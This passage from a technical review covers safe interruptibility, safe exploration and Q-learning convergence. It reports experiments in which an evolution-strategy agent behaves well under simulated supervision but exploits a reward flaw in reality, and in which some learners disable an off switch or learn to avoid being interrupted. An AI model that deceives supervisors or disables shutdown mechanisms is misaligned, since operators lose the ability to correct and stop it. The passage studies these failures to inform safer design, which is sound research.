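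Their main result for Q-learning has a one-line proof. The Bellman optimality equation contains the rewards and the transition probabilities but not the function that modifies the actions. Its solution is therefore Q* for the unmodified process, however complicated the modifications are. Q-learning converges to Q* if the agent still visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Epsilon-greedy exploration alone can no longer guarantee this.

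Langlois and Everitt call Safe Sarsa "Virtual Sarsa" and classify it as on-policy because it samples a′ from the agent's current policy. By their definition, an on-policy algorithm can therefore ignore interruptions, as Q-learning does. This report classifies Safe Sarsa as off-policy under interruption because it learns the value of the base policy while the agent follows the interrupted one. This disagreement is about terminology, but Langlois and Everitt also show that two algorithms that both learn from the executed behaviour can respond differently to the same supervisor, which the distinction between on-policy and off-policy cannot explain.

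In their test, an agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. The reward for completing the task is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 more in either place. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real agent abort, which gives a reward of −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 runs. The average rewards in the last column follow from those policies.

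| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning and Safe Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

The evolution strategy is a form of policy search that varies the policy and keeps changes that earn more reward. It finds a policy that behaves well in simulation but exploits the flaw in the reward when it acts for real. Sarsa avoids the supervised task but does not learn to deceive the supervisor, because it accounts for interventions at later steps but ignores the one at the current step. The supervisor repeatedly catches the Q-learning agent, which never adapts. Langlois and Everitt argue that this may be the most desirable result, since it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

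The same indifference can be harmful. In one of two further tests, the agent can disable an off switch that may otherwise stop it on its way to the goal. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa did not disable the switch but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the action recorded were the one the agent chose instead of the one it carried out, because the random slips would then count as part of the environment. As with the warehouse robot, the designer decides which disturbances the agent should take into account by choosing which action to record.

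Q-learning also gives the agent no reason to protect the switch. If the quickest route to the goal ran over the button that disables the switch, the agent would take that route.

### Several learners

El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, except when Bob's car is so close that braking would be dangerous. Both cars lose time when Adam brakes, so Bob's car learns from these interruptions to follow too closely, even though nobody has ever interrupted it.

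Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not carry over to this setting, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and many multi-agent algorithms have no guarantee of reaching an optimum or even an equilibrium. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore look at single updates. Their dynamic safe interruptibility has two conditions, which must hold for all initiation rules and interruption policies:

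1. some θ with limit 1 allows infinite exploration;
2. given all the agents' current tables, the state and the action, the probability distribution of each agent's next table does not depend on θ.

A learning rule is neutral if neither the update formula nor the recorded experience depends on θ, given the state, the joint action and the tables. Q-learning is neutral because it records only the state, action, reward and next state. Sarsa also records the next action, which the operator may have forced, so it is not neutral, but Safe Sarsa is.

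#### Agents that see the joint action

A joint-action learner keeps one entry for each combination of all the agents' actions. Interruptions change which combinations occur, but they don't affect the reward or next state that follows a given combination. With a neutral rule and enough exploration, such agents satisfy both conditions. The drawback is the size of the table. Each of the ten two-action agents in the previous section would need 1,024 entries per state.

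Independent learners keep entries only for their own actions, which would be two in that example. They treat the other agents and those agents' interruptions as part of the environment.

#### The matching game

El Mhamdi and colleagues use a game with one state and two agents to prove that independent Q-learners fail the second condition. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0. Operators press both buttons at every step, and the interruption policies make the first agent play 0 and the second play 1.

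Suppose the second agent's table currently favours 1. If the first agent plays 0, they match only if the second ignores its operator, explores and happens to pick 0. The probability of this is

ε(1 − θ)/2.

With ε = 0.1, it is 0.05 without interruptions and 0.005 with θ = 0.9. The first agent's next Q-table therefore depends on θ, even though its update rule is plain Q-learning.

The long-run effect is worse than this one-step difference suggests. As θ approaches 1, interruptions make the first agent almost always play 0 and the second almost always play 1. The first therefore learns that playing 1 earns a reward of nearly 1 and playing 0 earns almost nothing, while the second learns the opposite. Each has learned the best reply to the other's interruption policy, so when the interruptions stop, the first plays 1, the second plays 0, and they get no reward. Joint-action learners would have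 learned that both matching combinations give a reward of 1.

### Discarding interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues restore the property by having every agent receive a signal at the end of each step if any agent obeyed an interruption. All the agents discard the steps with this signal, so in the remaining steps every agent followed its base policy. In the matching game, the second agent plays 0 in those steps with probability ε/2, whatever θ is. With this pruning, a neutral rule and enough exploration, independent learners also satisfy the definition. The exploration proof still holds because it counts only steps on which every agent ignores its operator.

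Pruning can discard nearly all the data. Under the corrected schedule from the previous section, each of two agents ignores its operator on the n-th visit with probability 1/n^(1/4). If the operators try to interrupt on every visit, the agents keep about 2,000 of the first million steps.

#### When discarding creates a bias

Whether it is safe to discard a step depends on what triggered the interruption. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, which both groups cite, gives an example with whole episodes. From the starting state s₀, action b is worth γ/2. Action a leads to s₁, which leads at random to s₃ or s₄. The average reward from s₁ is 1/3, so a is worth γ/3 and b is better.

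Now suppose an operator interrupts every episode that reaches s₃, and the agent deletes those episodes. In the remaining data, s₁ always leads to s₄, where the average reward is 2/3. Action a therefore appears to be worth 2γ/3, more than b. The agent switches to a, and so becomes more likely to reach s₃ and be interrupted. If s₃ and s₄ are equally likely and only s₄ gives a reward, deleting more than two thirds of the episodes through s₃ is enough to cause the switch.

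Discarding these episodes because of how they turned out makes the remaining sample unrepresentative. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that an interruption depends on the state before the action and not on the outcome. They also discard single steps rather than whole episodes, so the move from s₁ to s₃ would stay in the record and only the forced step in s₃ would be removed. Tsitsiklis's convergence proof similarly requires that the choice of which entry to update not depend on the result.

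With several independent learners, an interruption must not depend on the intended action either. Suppose the second agent in the matching game favours 0, with ε = 0.1, and its operator interrupts it only when it is about to play 0. Without interruptions, it would play 0 on 95% of steps. If it obeys 90% of the time, it plays 0 on only about 66% of the steps that remain after pruning, and the first agent's values are biased again. Many real safety filters also depend on the intended action, because they check it before it happens. A single Q-learner that sees its executed action does not have this problem and does not need pruning.

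### Choosing between equilibria

El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that, even when both conditions hold, interruptions can influence which of several good outcomes the agents settle on. Their definition ensures that interruptions cannot create a new equilibrium for the learning rule, but some state-action pairs still receive more updates than others, which may favour one existing equilibrium.

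Interruptions can determine which action joint-action learners choose in the matching game. Suppose the Q-table entries start at 0 and the step size at the k-th visit is 1/(k + 1). After n visits, the entry for a matching combination is n/(n + 1). Both matching entries converge to 1, but the one with more visits is always larger. If the operators keep forcing both agents to play 0, the agents will continue to choose 0 after the interruptions stop, and if the operators force 1, they will continue to choose 1. The agents lose nothing here because both outcomes give the same reward. In a game where the agents prefer different outcomes, the operators' habits could determine which agent benefits.

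El Mhamdi and colleagues do not offer a solution to this problem, but they suggest a stricter definition for agents that also predict their opponents' strategies. Under this definition, the second condition applies to every quantity that influences the choice of action, not just to the tables.

### Interruptions that the agent should plan for

An agent that assumes it will never be interrupted again can plan badly when the next interruption is certain. Suppose an agent in the corridor has learned Q*, and its operator forces it left on every fourth step. It goes right three times, is sent back to the start with a reward of 0.1, and begins again. It earns 0.025 per step on average and never reaches the reward in state 4. It would earn 0.1 per step by always going left.

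Orseau and Armstrong raise this case in their conclusion, using the example of an agent whose operator stops it for an hour every night at 2 a.m. They would want the agent to prepare for the interruption without resisting it, and they suspect that this needs a completely different solution. The obvious remedy, which reverses the earlier one, is to add the time until the next interruption to the state and treat the forced move as part of the environment. Q-learning would then learn to plan around the schedule. But if some action cancelled the interruption for a small loss of reward, Q-learning would also learn to take that action, because an uninterrupted agent in the corridor can earn 0.2 per step.

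#### Handing control back

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the interruption scheme to simulated drones. It adds a rule for when the supervisor returns control, and sets θ to 1 because a drone in service should always obey. The drone sees only part of the traffic around it, so it relies on a memory of past observations, and this memory keeps changing while someone else is steering.

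In about 15% of pairs of drone flights that began identically, one with an interruption and one without, the interrupted drone collided after regaining control and the other did not. Copying the memory from an interrupted flight into an otherwise undisturbed one also raised the collision rate, so the drone's changed position was not the only cause. Telling the drone when a supervisor had overridden it reduced that share to between 4% and 6%. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem for Q-learning does not address this problem, because it assumes that the agent observes the full state and needs no memory.

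Conrad and colleagues also exclude the interrupted steps when they adjust the drone's policy, but they keep those steps when they train the value estimates that guide the adjustment. A manoeuvre that tends to lead to a harmful interruption can therefore still receive a lower value, as it would under ordinary Sarsa. Excluding the interrupted steps from the policy adjustment does not by itself make the learner safely interruptible.

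#### Wider uses of the term

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, also separate a planning policy from an override that sometimes acts in its place. Their agent hands control to a trusted mentor at random times and whenever its own forecast of future reward falls too low. The planning policy maximises reward as if it would always stay in control, so it has no incentive to avoid the override.

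Elsewhere, "interruptibility" now often refers to the stopping mechanism rather than to what the agent learns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to mean that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which cites Orseau and Armstrong, adds that stopping one agent in a network also requires tracking the work it has delegated to others, and that operators need a safe way to resume after an unnecessary interruption. A Q-learner can satisfy Orseau and Armstrong's definition without any of these mechanisms, and an agent that has all of them but learns by ordinary Sarsa can still come to avoid the places where its operators interrupt it.

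## Harmful actions and states with no way back

Infinite exploration makes no exception for harmful actions. Three premises, each reasonable in itself, cannot all be true:

1. The agent's table must converge to Q* with probability 1, whatever the process and whatever the starting values. As earlier sections showed, this requires infinitely many visits to every state-action pair.
2. Some pair is harmful, in that every visit to it has at least some fixed chance of causing real damage.
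3. An acceptable learner causes damage only finitely often, or never.

If the agent keeps returning to the harmful pair, the conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that it causes damage infinitely often.

An operator with a stop button cannot remove the conflict. If the operator always presses it in time to block the harmful action, the agent has to ignore infinitely many presses to keep visiting the state-action pair, as the section on interruptions showed.

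How much this matters depends on the damage. With two actions and ε = c/n(s), where c is just below 1, an agent takes the action it already rates as worse about seven times in its first million visits to the state. The damage per step goes to zero, but the total grows without bound. That may be acceptable if the damage is a scratched bumper, but not if someone dies. Some damage also stops the agent from learning any further.

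### Traps

A trap is a set of states that the agent can enter but not leave. Suppose the corridor has a third action, "jump", which gives a reward of 0 and drops the agent into a pit. Every action in the pit gives 0 and leads back to the pit. Q* for jumping is 0, and the values of left and right do not change.

This process is not communicating, and no policy can visit all its state-action pairs infinitely often, because the agent can jump out of the corridor only once. With ε = 0.1, the agent jumps with probability at least 1/30 at every step, so it stays in the corridor for at most 30 steps on average. Fading exploration with ε = c/n(s) delays the jump but does not prevent it. If the agent stayed in the corridor forever, its jump probabilities would sum to infinity, so it eventually jumps with probability 1.

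The agent has a chance of surviving forever only if its probabilities of jumping have a finite sum. But when left looks best, an epsilon-greedy agent explores "jump" and "right" at the same rate, so a schedule that might save it from the pit might also stop it from ever finding the reward in state 4.

A process can be non-communicating without containing a trap. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, point out that designers often include states that the agent can never reach. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, the usual state space combines every position with every velocity, but the car cannot be at its leftmost position and moving right. The Q-learning entries for such states stay wrong, but this does no harm because no target ever uses them.

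States that the agent cannot reach harm optimistic algorithms, which assume that unvisited states are rewarding and keep trying to reach them. Fruit and colleagues therefore let their algorithm rule out a transition that it has not seen after many tries, and reconsider it from time to time. The algorithm's regret grows roughly like √T over T steps. However, they assume that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach, which excludes traps.

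Some such assumption is unavoidable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to permanent high reward, another leads to permanent disaster, and the agent cannot tell which is which. If heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and hell gives 0, no rule can guarantee more than half the best possible reward on average, because a rule that is more likely to choose one action gets less than half when that action leads to hell.

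### Asymptotic optimality

One way to define success in a world with traps is to ignore past mistakes. Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility does this by comparing the value of the agent's policy with that of the best policy, both starting from the agent's own history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the difference goes to zero with probability 1 in every environment of a given class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average difference over time does.

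An agent in the pit meets this standard, because no policy can do better from there. It loses 0.2 per step forever compared with what was possible at the start.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this forgiving standard is dangerous. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those with hidden states or changing rules. They scale values between 0 and 1 and assume that the true environment contains "no heaven", meaning that the agent's value eventually stays below some fixed number less than 1.

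They prove that for a strongly optimal agent, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible as long as some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause it with at least a fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which they call being incapacitated.

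The proof resembles the earlier argument about two corridors that differ only in a pair the agent never visits.

1. Suppose a situation recurs forever, but the agent carries out some plan there only five times.
2. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth time, and then pays the maximum reward forever. It is computable too, so the agent has to do well in it.
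3. The agent never carries out the plan a sixth time, so it has the same experience in both environments. In the second, one more try would be worth 1, but the agent's value stays below that by a fixed margin. This contradicts asymptotic optimality.
4. The agent therefore carries out every plan infinitely often wherever the opportunity keeps recurring. If a plan destroys it with probability at least q each time, it survives N separate tries with probability at most (1 − q)^N, which goes to zero.

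The full proof extends the argument to plans of several steps, one step at a time. A similar theorem covers weakly optimal agents, but only for situations that take up a positive share of all steps.

Q-learning is not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, although a GLIE schedule leads to the same outcome in the corridor with a pit. The outcome depends on how many environments the agent has to be ready for. If the designer can rule out in advance that the sixth jump leads to paradise, the agent can be allowed to stop jumping. The theorem's term "incapacitated" also covers harmless cases, such as a chess program that has no way to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge nobody would normally call incapacitated.

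An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs may stop exploring, and so avoid this outcome. Cohen and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to this change never coming. Trying the second action once at the start has a scaled value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the change will never come rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent then never tries the second action again. If the change comes at step 200, the agent will earn 0.5 per step from then on when it could have earned 1.

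### Ways out of the conflict

Every response to the conflict gives something up, and the guarantees that remain differ widely.

| Response | What it gives up | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator | the premise that every visit can cause real damage | convergence to the simulated process's Q* |
| Resets | the permanence of traps, but not the damage | convergence to Q* for pairs reachable from the start |
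| Removing actions | correct values for the removed pairs | convergence on the allowed pairs |
| Blocking actions by history | the premise that damage depends only on the state and action | convergence to Q*, if every pair can still be visited |
| Asking a mentor | the aim of optimal behaviour | at least the mentor's value in the long run |
| Permanent randomness | convergence to Q* and to greedy behaviour | convergence to other values, and none after an attack |
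| Stopping at a chosen accuracy | exact convergence with probability 1 | near-optimality among safe policies, with high probability |

### Simulators, resets and replay

A simulated crash hurts nobody, so an agent can repeat it without end. Its Q-table then converges to the simulator's Q*, which is only as accurate as the simulator's rewards and transition probabilities. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) applies simulation to interruptions. When the operator presses the interrupt button, the agent keeps acting in a virtual world, where it appears to collect reward as before. The operator's order takes effect in the real world, so the agent can keep exploring without ignoring it.

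Resetting the agent after every fall into the pit allows it to visit every state-action pair infinitely often, but the falls still cause harm. For example, a driving program can continue in a new car after a crash, but replacing the car doesn't undo the crash.

An agent can also replay a few bad experiences instead of repeating them. In *Replay For Safety*, Szlak and Shamir (2021) let Q-learning update from both memory and fresh steps. They prove that if the probabilities of replaying each experience converge, the Q-table converges to the optimal values of a mixture of the real process and the replayed one. The designer can therefore bias the result by choosing what to replay. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 otherwise, for an average of 0.4. If half the updates replay the −5, the agent learns a value of −2.3 (with γ = 0) and avoids the action. This makes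 the greedy policy more cautious, but the agent still has to take the dangerous action while exploring to get fresh samples.

### Removing actions in advance

The most direct response is to forbid the harmful action and leave it out of the maximum in the target. If the agent visits all the remaining pairs infinitely often, their entries converge to the optimal values of the reduced process. Removing "jump" from the corridor leaves the best policy available. Removing "right" in state 4 rules that policy out, and the agent cannot detect the loss from its table, as with the missing pair in an earlier section.

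#### Blocking an action only after certain histories

Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, asks when a supervisor can restrict an agent without losing the original Q*. The supervisor's restrictions depend on how the agent reached a state. For example, a robot with a faulty motor may break down if it turns right twice in a row. The supervisor blocks a right turn only if the robot has just made one, so the robot can still try turning right in the same state if it got there by a different move.

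Chen proves that this preserves optimality exactly when, for every state-action pair, some permitted sequence of actions reaches the state and then takes the action. Optimality here means that every pair has a positive probability of being visited in each episode. This is enough for infinitely many visits to every pair because the episodes restart and the behaviour policy stays fixed.

In a four-by-four grid, a ban on two consecutive moves right passes the test. The agent can reach the second square of the top row by going down, right and up, and then move right. A rule that allows a move right only immediately after a move down fails, because no move down ends in the top row, so the agent can never move right there. In the corridor, even a ban on four consecutive moves right would fail. Moving left always returns the agent to the start, so it can reach state 3 only by moving right three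 times in a row, and it could never move right from there.

Checking the condition in advance requires a known, deterministic environment. The condition also rules out permanently banning any state-action pair, so the method cannot protect an agent from an action that is harmful in a given state regardless of how the agent got there. Because the Q-table converges to the Q* of the unrestricted problem, its greedy policy may break the supervisor's rule once the supervisor is gone.

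#### Shields

A shield is a program that keeps a learner from carrying out unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) gives a simple argument that learning with a shield can still converge. The shield and the original process together form a new Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges in this one. If the learner proposes only unsafe actions, the shield substitutes a safe one drawn from a probability distribution. This distribution must stay fixed, because otherwise the outcome probabilities for the same proposal would change over time and the combination would not be a Markov decision process.

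Shielding can reconcile infinite exploration with safety by treating each action as a proposal that the shield can block. The agent can propose "jump" infinitely often and learn what follows from the proposal without ever jumping. The table converges to the optimal values of the shielded process, not to the original Q*. Safety depends on whether the shield correctly identifies the unsafe actions.

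Shields can also limit a risk that can't be eliminated. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from an upper bound on the risk in each state, and the bound for the initial state must not exceed the permitted level p. Every policy that depends only on the current state of the shielded process is then safe, and the best of these policies achieves almost as much reward as the best safe policy in the original process. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports no safety violations during training and proves that its method preserves the underlying algorithm's convergence properties when policies are restricted to safe ones.

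### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. It hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. Its initial beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn, so this probability goes to zero. In the long run, its policy performs at least as well as the mentor's, and possibly better.

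They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee could still walk into a trap if it wrongly believed the way was safe.

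### Permanent randomness against an adversary

An agent may also have a reason to keep acting randomly after it has learned everything it needs. Åslund (2018), in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, considers an attacker who corrupts what the agent observes, and illustrates the danger with three states:

- From y, action a leads to z and action b leads to x. Both pay 0.1.
- From z, b pays 16 and leads back to y, while a costs 30 and leaves the agent in z.
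- From x, a pays 15 and leads back to y, while b costs 1 and leaves the agent in x.

The best policy alternates between y and z. The operator can interrupt the agent only in y. If an attacker makes z look like y, a greedy agent repeatedly takes action a in z, losing 30 each time, and the operator cannot stop it. An epsilon-greedy agent takes action b with probability ε/2, so at ε = 0.05 it escapes after 40 steps on average.

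The drawback is that the agent makes random mistakes even when nobody attacks it. If its values account for these mistakes, the route through z is better than the one through x only when ε is below 1/15, whatever the discount factor. Above that, the agent prefers the safer route through x.

Åslund replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with an average that reflects the permanent randomness. The table then converges to the best values achievable with that randomness if the process is communicating, the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, and no attack has happened yet. If every action keeps a fixed positive probability, obedience can rise as fast as θ = 1 − c′/n(s), where c′ is a constant between 0 and 1.

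Near a cliff, however, an agent that gives every action a fixed probability falls at a steady rate. Åslund therefore lets the probabilities of the lowest-ranked actions fade to zero while others keep a permanent share. This requires knowing how many actions near the edge can be unsafe. It also makes the agent safe only in the limit, and the convergence proof depends on the falls that still occur. In one proposed schedule, the probability of a fading action decreases like 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the edge, so without interruptions the expected number of falls grows like √n.

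### Stopping at a chosen accuracy

Exploration can end if an approximate answer is good enough. For an action with rewards between 0 and 1, 265 independent tries are enough to estimate the mean reward to within 0.1 with probability 99%, by Hoeffding's inequality. Ending exploration limits the damage but does not prevent it, so recent methods are also designed to predict which states or policies are safe before the agent tries them.

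*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) confines the agent to states that it has certified as safe and adds new ones as its estimates improve. Exploration ends after a bounded number of steps. With high probability, the resulting policy is within 2β/(1 − γ) of the best policy that stays in the safe region, where β is the chosen accuracy. At γ = 0.9 this is 20β, so guaranteeing a loss below the corridor's margin of 0.06 would require β below 0.003. The method's assumptions set a lower limit on β, which may rule out a value that small.

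*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) also deals with traps. Its learner selects only trajectories that, even allowing for error, are likely enough both to stay safe and to let it return for a reset.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gives perhaps the strongest recent guarantee. Its algorithm, SOOPER, satisfies the safety constraint throughout learning, and its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The guarantee relies on a cautious policy that the designer supplies in advance and on a learned model whose error bounds hold.

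*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows limited violations in an initial estimation phase. With high probability, every policy the agent executes after that phase is safe, and so is the policy it finally returns. The total violation is at most the largest violation allowed per episode times the length of the initial phase.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that keeps every exploratory policy a fixed distance inside its safety limits. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the updates push the policy away from a limit when it comes close. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T iterations, where δ is the failure probability allowed for each iteration. A 99% guarantee over a million iterations therefore requires a δ of 10⁻⁸. The convergence theorem for Q-learning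 requires an endless run, for which no fixed positive δ gives any guarantee.

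## Q-learning with function approximation

The convergence theorem assumes a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair. A robot with a camera has far too many states for a table, and it rarely sees the same image twice. Such agents compute their Q-values from a limited number of adjustable weights, which is called function approximation. The weights let an agent estimate values for states it has never seen, but updating the value of one pair also changes the values of others.

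In the linear version, the designer describes each pair by a list of numbers, its features x(s, a). The agent multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get Q(s, a). After each step it changes the weights by

w ← w + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ] x(s, a).

The term in brackets is the same error as in the table version. A table is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Deep Q-learning replaces the weighted sum with a neural network.

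### Divergence with every pair visited forever

Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised a two-state process in which shared weights make the value estimates grow without limit. Adding a second action turns it into a small Q-learning problem. "Go" leads to state 2 from either state, and "back" leads to state 1. All rewards are 0, so Q* is 0 everywhere. The agent computes its value estimates from two weights, w and u, as follows.

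| State | Go | Back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | w | u |
| 2 | 2w | u |

Setting both weights to 0 gives Q* exactly. Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.1, and the agent starts in state 1 with w = 1 and u = 0. It repeats the sequence go, go, back, back, which covers all four state-action pairs.

1. It goes from state 1. The estimate is w and the target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, so w rises by 8%.
2. It goes from state 2. The estimate is 2w and the target is again 1.8w. The error is −0.2w, the feature of 2 doubles its effect, and w falls by 4%.
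3. It goes back twice. These steps change only u, which stays below w.

Each round multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.96 ≈ 1.037, so w is about 37 after 100 rounds and about 5 × 10¹⁵ after 1,000. Smaller steps do not prevent this growth. If the agent chooses its actions by tossing a fair coin, w grows by an average of 0.1αw per step, so it goes to infinity even with step sizes that meet the theorem's conditions. Tabular Q-learning would converge to 0 from the same experience.

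The Bellman operator is still a contraction here. It changes the values of "go" from w and 2w to 1.8w in both states, which reduces the largest error from 2w to 1.8w. But only a weight of 0 gives both states the same value. The least-squares fit, counting both states equally, is 1.08w and 2.16w, so the largest error rises to 2.16w.

Some approximations avoid this problem. If the designer groups the pairs and gives each group one value, the best fit is an average of the group's targets, and averaging cannot increase the largest error. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, lists this kind of grouping among the few cases with an established convergence theory.

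With a table, the visit frequencies affect only the speed of learning, as long as the visits never stop. In the two-state example they determine whether w converges or diverges, because w rises when the agent goes from state 1 and falls when it goes from state 2. A greedy agent would always go, stay in state 2 and drive w to 0. An epsilon-greedy agent explores enough to make w diverge if ε is above 2/3, and this threshold drops to about 0.08 when γ is 0.99.

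Leemon Baird's better-known example from 1995 behaves the same way. It has seven states, and one action always leads to state 7 while the other leads to a random one of the remaining six. Baird's agent took the first action with probability 1/7, which spread its visits evenly over the states, and its weights diverged when the discount factor was large enough. Meyn's version has 14 weights, which can represent any table of the 14 action values exactly, so a lack of capacity cannot explain divergence. Meyn gave state 7 a reward of 10 and used epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.5. The values converged for γ = 0.95 and diverged for γ = 0.99. With much smaller values of ε, they converged for γ = 0.99 too.

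### Exploration rules that keep the weights bounded

Tabular Q-learning with infinite exploration can converge only to values for which the average temporal-difference error of every state-action pair is zero. When pairs share weights, it can converge wherever the error times the features averages to zero over the agent's long-run visits, even if the average errors of individual pairs are not zero. This condition, called the projected Bellman equation, may have no solution, and any solutions depend on the behaviour policy.

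*Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) shows how this can go wrong with a single weight and an agent that always chooses between two actions by tossing a coin. Depending on the costs and features, the equation has one stable solution, none, or two. When there are two, the weight diverges to minus infinity if it starts below the lower solution.

Meyn's 2023 paper shows that a suitable behaviour policy prevents such runaway growth. With probability ε the agent explores at random, and otherwise it uses softmax with a temperature that rises with the weights. A simple form of the rule is

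τ = max(1, ‖w‖)/κ,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and κ is a constant. Once ‖w‖ exceeds 1, doubling all the weights doubles the Q-values and the temperature together, so the action probabilities stay the same. Meyn proves that the weights eventually stay within a fixed bound, with probability 1, if κ is large enough and

0 < ε < (1 − γ)²/((1 − γ)² + γ²).

The projected Bellman equation then has at least one solution. The theorem also requires that, under random exploration, the features are not redundant and visits have a single long-run distribution.

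The upper limit on ε comes from the mismatch between the agent's actions and the actions used in its targets. A nearly greedy agent usually takes the action whose value appears in the target. In the long run, the state-action pair in the target then has nearly the same distribution as the current pair, so their values have about the same average size, and the factor γ shrinks the target's value. Random actions make the two distributions less alike. The table below compares Meyn's limit with the value of ε at which w starts to grow in the two-state example under epsilon-greedy exploration.

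| γ | Meyn's limit on ε | w grows when ε is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.0028 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |

Meyn's limit has to work for every suitable process and set of features, so it is much stricter than this example requires. It can also make exploration very slow. In the corridor, an agent with ε at the limit of 0.012 that otherwise always went left would have about a 1 in 120 billion chance of completing five exploratory steps to the right, compared with 1 in 3.2 million at ε = 0.1.

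For exact epsilon-greedy exploration, Meyn proves only that a solution exists below the same limit on ε if the agent may break ties at random. The theorem does not guarantee that the weights stay bounded, because abrupt changes in the greedy action again complicate the analysis.

Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, add a rate. They use the temperature rule above with a floor of ε/|A| on each action, and they too need a small enough ε and a large enough κ. They assume that uniformly random actions can take the agent from any state to any other, without forcing it into a fixed cycle. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, apart from an offset, the mean of ‖w‖² after t steps is at most

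B₁‖w₀‖²/t^c + B₂,

where w₀ is the starting vector and B₁, B₂ and c are positive constants. The influence of the starting weights fades, but B₂ remains. The weights could therefore keep wandering inside the bound forever, or settle on a poor policy. For a table, Liu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error itself goes to zero, with any positive ε and an ordinary softmax.

They also ran linear Q-learning on a version of Baird's example with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, and the weights stayed bounded for 1,500 steps in all ten runs. In their description, however, every action leads to state 7, so the agent would never leave that state. This would make the test much easier than Baird's and would violate the theorem's assumption about reachable states.

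### Stable but wrong values

Even when the weights stay bounded and the features can represent Q*, the agent may learn the wrong values. Mehta and Meyn give an example with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, in which the agent minimises costs. One feature is Q* itself, and the other is the optimal value table for different costs. The weights (1, 0) therefore give Q* exactly, but with ε = 0.001 and κ = 20 there is a second stable solution near (0, 1). Mehta and Meyn ran 500 trials of 5,000 steps from the same starting weights, which they chose so that trials could reach either solution, and about half approached each one.

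At the second solution, the agent prefers action 0 in state 0, although action 1 is optimal in both states. The published costs and transition probabilities give its policy an expected discounted cost of 6.56 from state 0, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy. (The paper's table has 3.56 instead of 6.56, apparently a misprint.) Taking action 1 once in state 0 and then returning to its usual policy would reduce the cost to 5.10, but the agent estimates it at about 8.57.

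The agent keeps trying the better action, though rarely, so infinite exploration holds. In tabular Q-learning, those visits would eventually correct the estimate. Here the second feature is accurate for the two state-action pairs that the agent visits on almost every step. Correcting the value of a rarely visited pair also changes the values of these two, and their frequent updates then move the weights back.

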